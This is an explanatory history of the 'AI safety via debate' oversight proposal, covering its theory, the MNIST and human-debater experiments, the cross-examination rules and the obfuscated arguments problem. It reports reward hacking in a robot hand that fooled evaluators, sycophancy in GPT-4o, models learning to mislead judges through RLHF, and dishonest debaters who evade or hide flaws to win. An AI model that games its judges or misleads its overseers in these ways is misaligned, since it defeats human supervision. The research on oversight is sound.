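# AI safety via debate at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, 2018 to 2026

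## The 2018 OpenAI proposal and the problem it addressed

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge. The judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks a winner, and both systems learn from the verdict. The hope is that honest answers will come to win, because each system earns its reward by exposing the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei described the scheme in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute have worked on it since, and some continued that work after moving from one of these organizations to another.

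Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. A laboratory can study such a method for years without using it in production training, the training that shapes the models it releases. A safety method used only in research experiments does not protect the users of those models. Whether debate reaches production training could depend on what the theory and experiments show, and on where the few people who work on it go and what they come to believe.

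### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and giving it a numerical reward when it does well. The rules of a game such as Go determine the reward, but for most useful tasks nobody can write down a rule for calculating it. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues used human comparisons instead. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A second model, the reward predictor, learns to predict these choices, and the program learns to maximise the predicted reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Companies now train chatbots with descendants of this method, called reinforcement learning from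 human feedback (RLHF).

OpenAI also described an early failure with a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, which fooled evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The fix was possible because someone could see what had gone wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system learns to collect the reward without doing the task, or judge hacking when the reward is a judge's approval.

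Related problems have appeared in released models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it said "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). This is good evidence that users' approval of a response doesn't always match its quality, but weaker evidence about whether people can judge that quality, since users may have clicked on what pleased them without checking it.

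Researchers disagree about how much RLHF teaches models to mislead careful evaluators in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to check a model's output from before and after RLHF, allowing three minutes for answers about long passages and ten for computer programs. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On the passages, approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 points. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique published in ICLR Blogposts, reviews the code and concludes that major bugs may account for much of the effect. Its corrected version of one experiment did not support the original claims. Both papers accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

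Judging work becomes harder as the task grows. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gave economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network as examples of work "beyond human scale". One person cannot do such work or take in enough of it to judge how well it was done. The economy's later performance might show whether a policy was good, but a system that received such feedback only once every few years would learn very slowly.

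Irving and colleagues described this as a series of increasingly difficult cases. In the easiest, a person can show the machine what to do. In the next, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success, as with the backflip. In harder cases, an answer looks right but contains a flaw that the person would miss, so it helps to have another system point out flaws. But a flaw it points out may not be real, and somebody then has to point that out too. Continuing this exchange results in a debate.

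### The debate game

In a debate, both debaters receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss.

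During training, one network plays both sides, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go through self-play. At first both debaters are poor, and either needs only a slightly better argument to win. As each side improves, the other needs a stronger argument. To save human time, a reward predictor of the kind described above can learn to imitate the judge and decide most of the debates, while people judge only a sample. After training, if the best opening move is a correct answer, a user can ask a question and take the network's opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

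The debaters can also argue about things too large to show a judge. If the task is to write a hundred-page report, for example, each debater writes one and then quotes small parts of either report to show why its own is better. The judge does not have to read either report in full, provided that the quotes are genuine. But debate cannot help with evidence that nobody can reveal.

The proposal gives the two debaters strictly opposed interests, so each has a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but thought this would make matters worse. The designers have no definition of honesty that they could turn into a reward, and two debaters with a common interest could settle on the same consistent falsehood.

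The proposal depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate": "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The researchers said that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. They hoped that, if it did, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy. They also hoped that ordinary training methods would find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as ones trained with no safety measures.

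Their everyday example is a dispute over a holiday. Alice says "Alaska". A judge who hears only that has no idea whether somewhere better exists. Bob says "Bali", which sounds warmer, and Bob is ahead. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of passports, and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. (A well-trained Alice would have foreseen Bob's reply and perhaps chosen a different objection, so the dialogue illustrates the form of the game better than it illustrates good play.)

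The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration that bears on Alaska and Bali, such as the beaches, the summer temperatures and the month. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice gave up on Alaska and said "Hawaii" instead, Bob would win, because Bali was enough to defeat her first answer. All the possible arguments and replies form a branching tree, and the debate follows only one path through it, so it can be short even when the full case is enormous. If both players are strong and Alice's answer survives on the path Bob thought most damaging, that is evidence that it would have survived on the others.

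In the intended game, debaters pick their own answers, so neither has to lie. Experimenters, however, usually assign an honest debater to defend the correct answer and a dishonest debater to defend a wrong one, so that they can measure which side wins.

### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues took their main theoretical argument from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems into classes by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The argument uses three of these classes.

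P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Sorting a list is in P. NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is very hard. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Finding a colouring may require a vast search, but anyone can check one by looking at each border. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes working out who wins many board games under perfect play, as long as the games have a limit on their length. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most theorists believe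 that each class is larger than the one before, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues modelled the human judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time and returns "true" or "false". Alone, H can answer the questions in the complexity class P. With one adviser, who supplies a proof x for H to check, it can answer the questions in NP. The answer to question q is then yes when ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there exists". They compared the first case to training on human demonstrations and the second to training on human approval.

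A single adviser is of little help to a judge checking a claim such as "White can force a win from this position". Showing the first move doesn't prove the claim, because White must be able to win whatever Black replies. A second debater has a strong incentive to produce the most damaging reply, so the judge needs to see only that one.

A small game shows the pattern. Alice picks a number x from 1, 2 and 3. Bob then picks y from the same three numbers, and Alice picks z. Alice has claimed that she can always make the total come to 6. Written out, her claim is

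∃x ∀y ∃z: x + y + z = 6

where ∀ means "for all". Alice makes the "there exists" moves and Bob makes the "for all" moves. The claim is true, and Alice wins by opening with 2: if Bob plays 1, 2 or 3, she answers 3, 2 or 1. Had she opened with 1, Bob could have played 1 and left her needing a 4. Suppose instead that she had claimed a total of 8. That claim is false. Bob plays 1 whatever her opening, and the most she can reach is 7. In both cases the judge does nothing except add three numbers.

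In a game of a hundred moves, the judge adds a hundred numbers, while the number of possible games exceeds 10 to the power 47. This game has an easy shortcut that makes searching through them unnecessary. Many games in PSPACE have no known shortcut, but the judge still has little to do at the end.

A debate with a fixed number of moves lets the judge settle a class of questions somewhere between NP and PSPACE, and each extra move extends the class. The 2018 paper proves that if the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, meaning that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because it uses a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of alternating ∃ and ∀ quantifiers with an easy check at the end. Irving and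 colleagues added the interpretation of those quantifiers as turns in a training game.

Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true. This combines two guarantees that later work on debate treats separately. Completeness means that a correct claim can win, as when the total is 6 and Alice has a strategy that beats anything Bob does. Soundness means that a false claim can be defeated, as when the total is 8 and Bob has a strategy that beats anything Alice does. A scheme can have one without the other, since a judge who believes everything gives completeness without soundness, and a judge who rejects everything gives the reverse.

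The paper's example of counting prime numbers is closer to how people imagine a debate narrowing to a single point. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes between 1 and 16, when there are 6. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and she says 4 in the lower half and 3 in the upper. The lower count is right, so the upper one is false, and Bob challenges it. She divides again, claiming 1 prime from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob picks the second group. After two more divisions Alice has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge checks that one number and Alice loses. She can choose where to put the false count, but at each division her two counts must add up to the false total, so at least one of them is false. For numbers with n binary digits, the range holds about 2 to the power n candidates, but the debate needs only about n rounds. Researchers use the term recursive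 debate for a debate that splits a claim into subclaims in this way and continues over one of them.

The theorem holds under conditions that no real debate meets. Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so Bob always knows which half of the range contains the false count, however long that would take to compute. The judge is slow but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They drew the narrower conclusion that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the system. The assumption of unlimited computing power later caused the most trouble, when researchers testing debate with people found long false arguments whose flaw neither side could locate.

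### The experiment with handwritten digits

In 2018 language models could not argue well enough to debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea without language, using images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters used pixels instead of statements. They could see the image and the judge could not, so their advantage over the judge was in knowledge instead of reasoning ability.

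The judge was a small neural network. The researchers first trained it to identify a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels, then kept it fixed. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four.

At the start of each debate, the honest debater declared the true digit and the dishonest debater declared a different one. They then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time, until the judge had six pixels, or four in the shorter game. The judge scored the two declared digits, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

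For each picture, the researchers played out all nine possible lies and counted the picture as a loss if any of them succeeded. On a fixed set of pixels, preferring the right digit to each of the other nine is the same as picking it out of all ten, so the judge did not do better simply because it had two digits to choose between instead of ten.

The declaration made a large difference. The researchers also ran a version in which the dishonest debater did not have to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge named any wrong one. Accuracy was then 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still better than with random pixels but by much less. An honest debater that knows which lie it faces can pick the pixels that refute it, but otherwise it has to guard against all nine wrong digits at once. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues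 attributed this to the rule that players could uncover only non-black pixels, which kept the honest debater from showing a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

The result supports the central claim in one narrow setting but leaves most of the proposal untested. The debaters chose their pixels without any training, using a tree search that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and ran the judge on every one. The experiment therefore approximated optimal play, but it did not show whether self-play training would find such play. It also did not test debate in language or with human judges. Debaters who argue in sentences can make false claims, which the pixel game did not allow, and human judges can be swayed by appeals to their existing opinions or lack the background to follow an argument. OpenAI began to study debate with people by putting up a website where they could play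 a cat-or-dog version of the game, a first step towards the tests with human debaters that it ran over the next two years.

### Amplification, the scheme debate came from

Debate grew out of an earlier idea of Christiano's called amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, sending each to a copy of the current model, and combining the replies. The model is then trained to give the combined answer in one step. The improved model helps the person answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an exponentially large team of people.

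Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Training on the true answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned almost as quickly and needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. But a hand-written program split the questions instead of a person, and Christiano and colleagues said the experiments did not show whether people can break down interesting real problems.

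Debate and amplification both work on a large tree of questions. Amplification relies on every subanswer being right, while in debate the opponent picks the subanswer most likely to be wrong and the players argue only about that one. The two schemes correspond to equivalent definitions of PSPACE, debate to adversarial games of polynomial length and amplification to recursion of polynomial depth, so in theory they can solve about the same range of problems. They differ in who has to find the right subquestion, which is the hard part, and in who answers it. An independent copy of the model answers each subquestion in amplification, whereas in debate the answer comes from a player with a position to defend.

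In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (March 2019), Irving, then on OpenAI's safety team, explained why he preferred debate to amplification. He gave the example of a hiring decision in which a candidate's name suggests their race and sways the evaluator without the evaluator noticing. In amplification, the evaluator would have to think of asking whether the name was affecting them, and might never do so, whereas in a debate one of the debaters could point it out.

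He also described how the idea came to him. He had been imagining a system that answers questions, with a second module to explain the answers and a third to explain the explanations, but the design seemed hopelessly elaborate. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, then showed how much a system could gain from search in a zero-sum game. If the second module looked for flaws in the answer and the third looked for flaws in the second's criticisms, his design would become a zero-sum game too.

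### Hopes and doubts in 2018 and 2019

In the interview, Irving gave two main reasons for optimism. The first was that even short debates are powerful, because an answer that survives any objection an opponent could choose is already fairly strong after only a couple of moves. The second was that debate posed safety as a kind of problem machine learning already handled well, a two-player zero-sum game in which both sides see everything. Such games are also easier in theory. An equilibrium of a small two-player zero-sum game can be computed in polynomial time, while no polynomial-time method is known for games with more players or partly shared interests.

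Irving's largest worry was the human judge. The 2018 paper's long section on ways debate could fail also begins with people, who suffer from belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need to refute it with premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues reasoned that there must be some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' strength limits the outcome, but they did not know whether people reach it. They suggested majority votes, training for judges, and choosing judges who show less bias on independent tests, among other remedies. They also thought it might be enough to know which questions people cannot judge and avoid those.

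Even an unbiased judge has to be able to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, and the judge checks its logic without knowing what half of the words mean. They expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but is not. Informal reasoning could be harder to judge, since an expert's concepts are often hard to break into steps that an outsider can check. In 2019, Irving added that the plan assumes judging is easier than debating. If a model of the judge had to reach human level before it could train the debaters, someone would first have to make that model trustworthy by other means.

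The debaters may also be too weak. Irving gave the example of a debate over whether black swans exist, in a world that contains exactly one. The debater who denies it can challenge the other to produce the bird. A perfect opponent would find it, but a real one may fail and lose to a false claim. Irving said that the case for short debates depends heavily on very strong debaters.

Some easy questions are awkward to debate. To defend a figure for the average height of all people, a debater has to repeatedly split the world's population in half, as in the example with primes. Irving's fix was to draw a person at random and score each debater by how far its figure is from that person's height. He had no settled fix for judgements that rest on pattern recognition, such as a forecast of rain from someone who has seen a lot of weather but can give no further reason. He thought debate might fail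 to compete with other training methods if it could not use such intuitions.

Training poses another problem, because self-play's success in Go does not guarantee that it will settle on a stable strategy in other games. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to catch, forget how to catch them. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. They also admitted that training a very capable system to be convincing "sounds dangerous". They argued that the opponent has every incentive to point out manipulation, and that short statements leave little room for it. This defence depends on the opponent recognising the manipulation in time. Irving wanted to strengthen it with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, so that a debater could point to what its opponent had computed. As of 2019,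 nobody had combined debate with interpretability.

The most direct worry for production training was the amount of computation required. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's post announcing the paper, warned that agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained simply to answer, so debate might be displaced by more efficient but less safe methods. The paper adds that a network may have to use part of its capacity to play the game, and that laboratories are less likely to adopt a method that produces weaker systems. The researchers hoped that arguing against one's own conclusions is a good way to think, in which case the benefits of the training would offset these drawbacks, but they had no measurements either way.

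When Irving gave the interview, OpenAI's language prototypes did not yet involve a real exchange of arguments. A single model answered a question and a person judged the answer, which he called a debate of zero steps or one. He expected progress in language modelling to make longer debates possible. Until then, he said, the way to find out whether people could judge a debate was to have people play both debaters and the judge. OpenAI was looking for social scientists because nobody on the project had run an experiment of that kind.

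## OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, 2018 to 2020

Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) made the general case for testing debate with people while language models could not yet argue well enough. People who knew a subject would debate in place of capable AI systems, and someone who did not know it would judge.

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) used the example of a layperson who hires a physicist to explain what such a test could show. If the physicist is paid according to how good the answers look to the layperson, the physicist can get away with lazy or wrong ones. Rules under which the physicist earns more by answering honestly might also work for an AI system that knows more than its supervisors. If nobody can find such rules for human experts, it will probably also be hard to train an AI system on the judgement of people who know less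 than it does.

A failure with human debaters would be more convincing than a success. Irving and Askell expected the problem to get harder as AI systems improved, so a method that failed with people would be unlikely to work later. A success might only mean that the human debaters were not very good at lying. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that rules that worked with human debaters could still fail with superhuman ones.

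### Early games

A debate experiment needs a question whose answer the researchers know, a plausible wrong answer, and some facts that the judge can check. The full proof must also be too long to fit in the debate, or the honest debater could write it out. Irving and Askell wanted to learn whether honesty was the winning strategy, which is harder to measure than whether honest players usually win. Honest debaters picked at random might win only because their opponents had not practised lying.

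In the cat-or-dog game on OpenAI's website, both debaters saw a photograph, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, one pixel from each of them. The honest debater won most informal games by forcing the liar to defend claims about smaller and smaller regions. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because people struggle to invent details that fast. An AI system might not, so Irving and Askell doubted that the honest debater's success would carry over to AI debaters.

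They also tried a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater had no way of noticing, and the judge believed the liar. In a second debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a class of logic problems, the judge could ask questions throughout. Each debater could truthfully quote one sentence from Wikipedia, but anything else they said could be a lie. This time the judge picked the honest debater, as did several other people who read the transcript. Irving and Askell offered the transcript only as an illustration, but concluded that the structure of a debate matters a great deal.

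In its post announcing the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI said it was looking for social scientists to work on these questions full time.

### The first design and the 90% target

A team at OpenAI called Reflection-Humans took up the work in the second half of 2019. Its main researchers were Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. They began with a conventional experiment in which two debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, would then read the transcripts and pick a winner.

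The team meant to compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines. The easier one was how often judges chose correctly before reading anything. The harder one was how often they did so after reading a single explanation, which might defend either the right answer or a wrong one. (Later researchers use a similar comparison called consultancy, in which one adviser argues unopposed.)

The Mechanical Turk workers hurried through the task even after screening, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably. Very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate and could still get it wrong, so careless judging could not fully explain the failures.

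The team then dropped the comparison with baselines and set an absolute target. Judges had to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Participants and experimenters also had to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage.

A few months earlier, Irving and Askell had suggested looking at relative results instead, such as one debate format beating another, because they thought these might carry over to advanced AI better than an absolute success rate would. Barnes and colleagues preferred the absolute target for two reasons. In theory, the honest debater has a systematic advantage because it can always steer the debate to the flaw in the other side's argument. If that were happening in practice, judges should be right almost every time, and a modest gain over a baseline would not show it. The absolute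 target was also much quicker to check, so the team could change the rules more often.

The ten-minute limit is also practical for training. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell said that teaching an AI system human values might take millions or tens of millions of short human interactions. Few organizations could supply that many verdicts if each took an hour.

The disadvantage was weaker evidence, because the team now ran most debates in-house and changed the rules each time it found a failure. It planned to run larger trials, bring in outside attackers and offer prizes for dishonest wins only once a set of rules seemed to work. Barnes later said on an AI safety podcast that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what the team had done (Filan, 2021).

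### Why physics puzzles

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that are hard to get right but need little calculation. It had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full while the judge saw only quotations. The physics problems had the advantage of involving concepts unfamiliar to the judge. Debate would have to handle such concepts to supervise expert systems.

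The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle at once. It avoided formal mathematics because it was already fairly confident that debate would work there. It dropped a question about how Slinky springs behave because videos settled the answer but none of the debaters could explain it. Other questions turned out to be ambiguous, which the researchers noticed when they tried to invent a dishonest argument for the supposedly wrong answer and found that answer quite reasonable.

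### Evasion and misleading frameworks

Free-text debates failed mainly because the dishonest debater would not stay on the weak part of their argument. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had a varying density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and added another question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides repeated their most persuasive points.

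Barnes told Filan that when two physicists each claim the other has made a mistake, a layperson cannot tell which claim to look into. Reading more carefully would not have solved this problem. The debaters do know where the mistake is, so the rules should use their knowledge. The team therefore adopted recursive debate in fixed rounds, in which whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

A dishonest debater could also mislead without saying anything false, by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent their turns attacking this breakdown never got to present a better one. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, warned of a related imbalance between attack and defence in competitive policy debating.

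The team responded by making the game symmetrical. Both debaters write at the same time, and each must build a positive case and can attack the other's. An objection can target the structure of an argument as well as a single claim, so the next round can be about the choice of framework.

### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Fixed rounds also gave debaters little space to define their terms, so a dishonest debater could exploit any vagueness. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the second claim is true, but the argument counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the second claim is false because only 7 remains. The dishonest debater waits to see which part the opponent attacks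 and then picks the meaning that protects it.

In general, the dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, using a weak meaning of X to defend the first step and a strong meaning to defend the second. The honest debater can ask which meaning is intended in the example about primes, but in a debate about unfamiliar physics, X may have more possible meanings than the debaters can sort out in the text a judge has time to read. The judge cannot simply punish vagueness, because the honest debater will sometimes be vague too.

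Barnes first considered having each debater list in advance every claim it might need, but no list could be long enough. Christiano described the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. She suggested posing the question to a version of the debater that does not know what happened later.

This became cross-examination, in which a debater can ask an earlier copy of its opponent what a statement meant. The system saves a copy of each debater every time it writes something. The copy has not seen the later attack, so it cannot tailor its answer to it. If the copies all give the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If their answers differ, it shows the judge the contradiction.

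### The rules

In every round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The players agree beforehand on a depth limit, the number of further rounds they may start.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four supporting claims. The argument, including the claim or objection it supports, may take up at most 250 characters.
2. Both debaters then write objections to each other's arguments, again at the same time. Each may raise any number, within a total of 250 characters.
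3. If the depth limit is above zero, each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. If anyone has challenged an objection, one challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and the depth limit falls by one. The winner of the new round wins the game.
5. If the depth limit is zero or the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge reads the transcript and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Earlier rounds serve only as context.

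A debater may cross-examine the opponent instead of making an argument. The debater picks one of the opponent's earlier claims, objections or answers and writes a question of up to 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, saved just after the opponent wrote the chosen text, replies in up to 200 characters. The debater can put the same question to about ten copies and choose which reply to show. This happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the parts that a debater quotes.

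OpenAI's team told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest. Anything both debaters accepted therefore counted as true, and a debater caught in a lie was supposed to lose. This made judging easier, because spotting a lie takes less expertise than weighing two long cases. The assumption will often be false during training, but the team argued that honesty is still the best strategy if it beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. The team did worry that rewarding only complete honesty would give a learning system no reward for becoming slightly less dishonest, when it may have to learn in such small steps.

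The write-up did not settle who should choose the objection for the next round. In its tests, the team let the dishonest debater choose, which made debates harder for the honest one. In 2021 Barnes described another solution, in which either debater can give up a small part of its score to choose. An honest debater can do this several times, because it will reach a real flaw, win, and regain the points. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument loses points and finds no flaw. Without this penalty, it could always force a draw by steering towards pointless questions, which would make the method useless.

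### A round about melting ice

One of the team's favourite questions is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. The air weighs almost nothing, so the ice melts into just enough water to fill that space.

In the team's worked example, an iceberg containing trapped air melts in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The honest debater might write: "The level stays the same. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The trapped air weighs almost nothing. The meltwater weighs what the ice did." Both arguments fit within 250 characters.

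Before objecting, the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent finished writing. The debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only of ice.

If the copy answers that it means only the ice, the claim about displacement is true, because more ice goes under water as the iceberg sinks. But this only makes up for the space that the submerged air took up, so the total displacement does not change. The honest debater therefore objects to the last step, because a rise in the ice's share does not make water spill. If the copy answers that it means ice and air together, the last step is sound, but the claim about displacement is false. The honest debater then objects that the air escapes instead of sinking lower.

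The dishonest debater now has to concede or challenge. If it concedes the objection about the ice's share, its own argument contains the reason why no water spills. If it challenges, the debaters can spend the next round on that single step, with the copy's answer as evidence. By the end, the judge need not understand buoyancy in general, only that one part of a total can grow while the total stays the same. (The dishonest debater could instead choose to continue with one of its own objections, for example to the claim that air weighs almost nothing, and the honest debater would have to defend that.)

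The copy might also refuse to choose, or reply that neither meaning is right. The team hoped the honest debater could then rephrase the question and eventually show the judge that its opponent was being evasive, but admitted that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rules.

People cannot be copied, so human debaters needed a substitute and could only approximate the game that the team wanted AI systems to play. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return the game to the earlier round, where the opponent commits to an answer and the debate resumes. This depends on good faith, since a losing player could keep going back forever. In another version, which the team had not tested, each debater has a partner who waits outside and later answers the question without knowing what happened next. If the other side's partner can tell the two answers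 apart, the questioned team loses. A reader of the post objected that a team with less than an even chance of winning should always demand this test, because a blind guess succeeds half the time.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Irving and colleagues had shown that ordinary debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. It cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can find the winner by trying every possible debate one at a time, which takes only enough memory to hold one transcript. Cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, a class like NP except that the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger.

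In a larger version of the earlier map problem, Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour a map with 2^n countries. The map is too large to print, but a short program can tell whether any two numbered countries share a border. The colouring is also too large for Alice to write down or for the judge to read.

In an ordinary debate, Bob can ask about only a tiny fraction of the countries. Alice sees each question in turn and can make up colours that fit her earlier answers, even if the whole map has no valid colouring. With cross-examination, Bob questions copies of Alice as she was at the start of the debate. He can ask one copy for a country's colour and another for its neighbour's, and neither knows what the other was asked. The copies' answers amount to a complete colouring that Alice has committed to without writing it down. If no valid colouring exists, at least two neighbours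 in it must have the same colour. Bob finds such a pair, and the judge checks two colours and one border. If Alice's copies answer at random, Bob can ask several of them about the same country until they contradict each other.

Barnes and colleagues illustrated the same idea with a very long computation whose intermediate states are too large for the judge to read. Without copies, the dishonest debater can describe the halfway state so vaguely that it seems to fit both halves. Copies give every bit of every state a definite answer, so the honest debater can lead the judge to a single incorrect step.

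The result depends on Bob knowing how Alice's copies will answer and being able to find the bad border among exponentially many. The team justified the first assumption by making both debaters copies of one model. The proof covers the second by assuming unlimited computing power, as the 2018 theorem did. Barnes told Filan that this assumption had come to worry her more.

The team also suspected that the new game had no equilibrium. A debater's copies have to give consistent answers that its opponent can't predict, but the opponent is a copy too. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, where teammates have no secret way to coordinate but lose unless they make the same move. If there is no stable way to play, training may not settle on honesty.

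Theorists have kept using cross-examination. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses it repeatedly to show that, for any problem that debate can decide, the number of queries the judge needs grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

### Whether judges reached 90%

Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "also seems to help in practice" and described several cases where it did. They gave no success rate for judges under the new rules.

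In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side. OpenAI also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. The judges again came from Mechanical Turk, but this time they went through a selection process. They had five minutes to judge the final round. Barnes expected the first small trial to reveal faults in the experiment before it could test the debate rules. The team was therefore still preparing to test the rules properly about eight months after the work described in the write-up.

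The write-up, the advertisement and Barnes's April 2021 interview do not report that judges met the 90% target. OpenAI had rules that its researchers found promising, but had published no measurement that could have supported using them in production training. By the time of the interview, Barnes was no longer working on debate. She said the team believed its rule changes had fixed ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right point. She did not think any rule change could deal with arguments too large for either debater to check.

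## The obfuscated arguments problem

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported a way of cheating that none of OpenAI's debate rules could stop. A dishonest debater can defend a false answer with a long argument that contains a fatal error, even though neither debater knows where the error is. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, and they had no fix for it. (Researchers proposed a remedy in 2025, a protocol called prover-estimator debate, which works under certain conditions.)

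Cross-examination and fixed rounds help honest debaters show the judge a flaw they have found, but against an obfuscated argument they have no specific flaw to point to.

### Why the judge cannot tell

A person can know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. For example, anyone shown twenty pages of algebra ending in 1 = 2 knows that there is an error, but may not be able to find it. Similarly, an honest debater who has solved a physics problem by a reliable method knows that an argument for a different answer must fail somewhere. If that argument is long and has only a few bad steps, the best the honest debater can say is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

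Now suppose that the honest debater presents a long argument in which every step is correct and necessary. The dishonest debater can reply that there is a mistake somewhere, but that it is too hard to find. In both debates, the judge sees one side present a complicated argument and say that it probably has no flaw, while the other side says that it probably has one. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct even if it is dishonest.

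No simple policy solves this problem for the judge. The debate would lose soundness if the judge accepted every long argument that passes a few spot checks, and completeness if the judge rejected them all.

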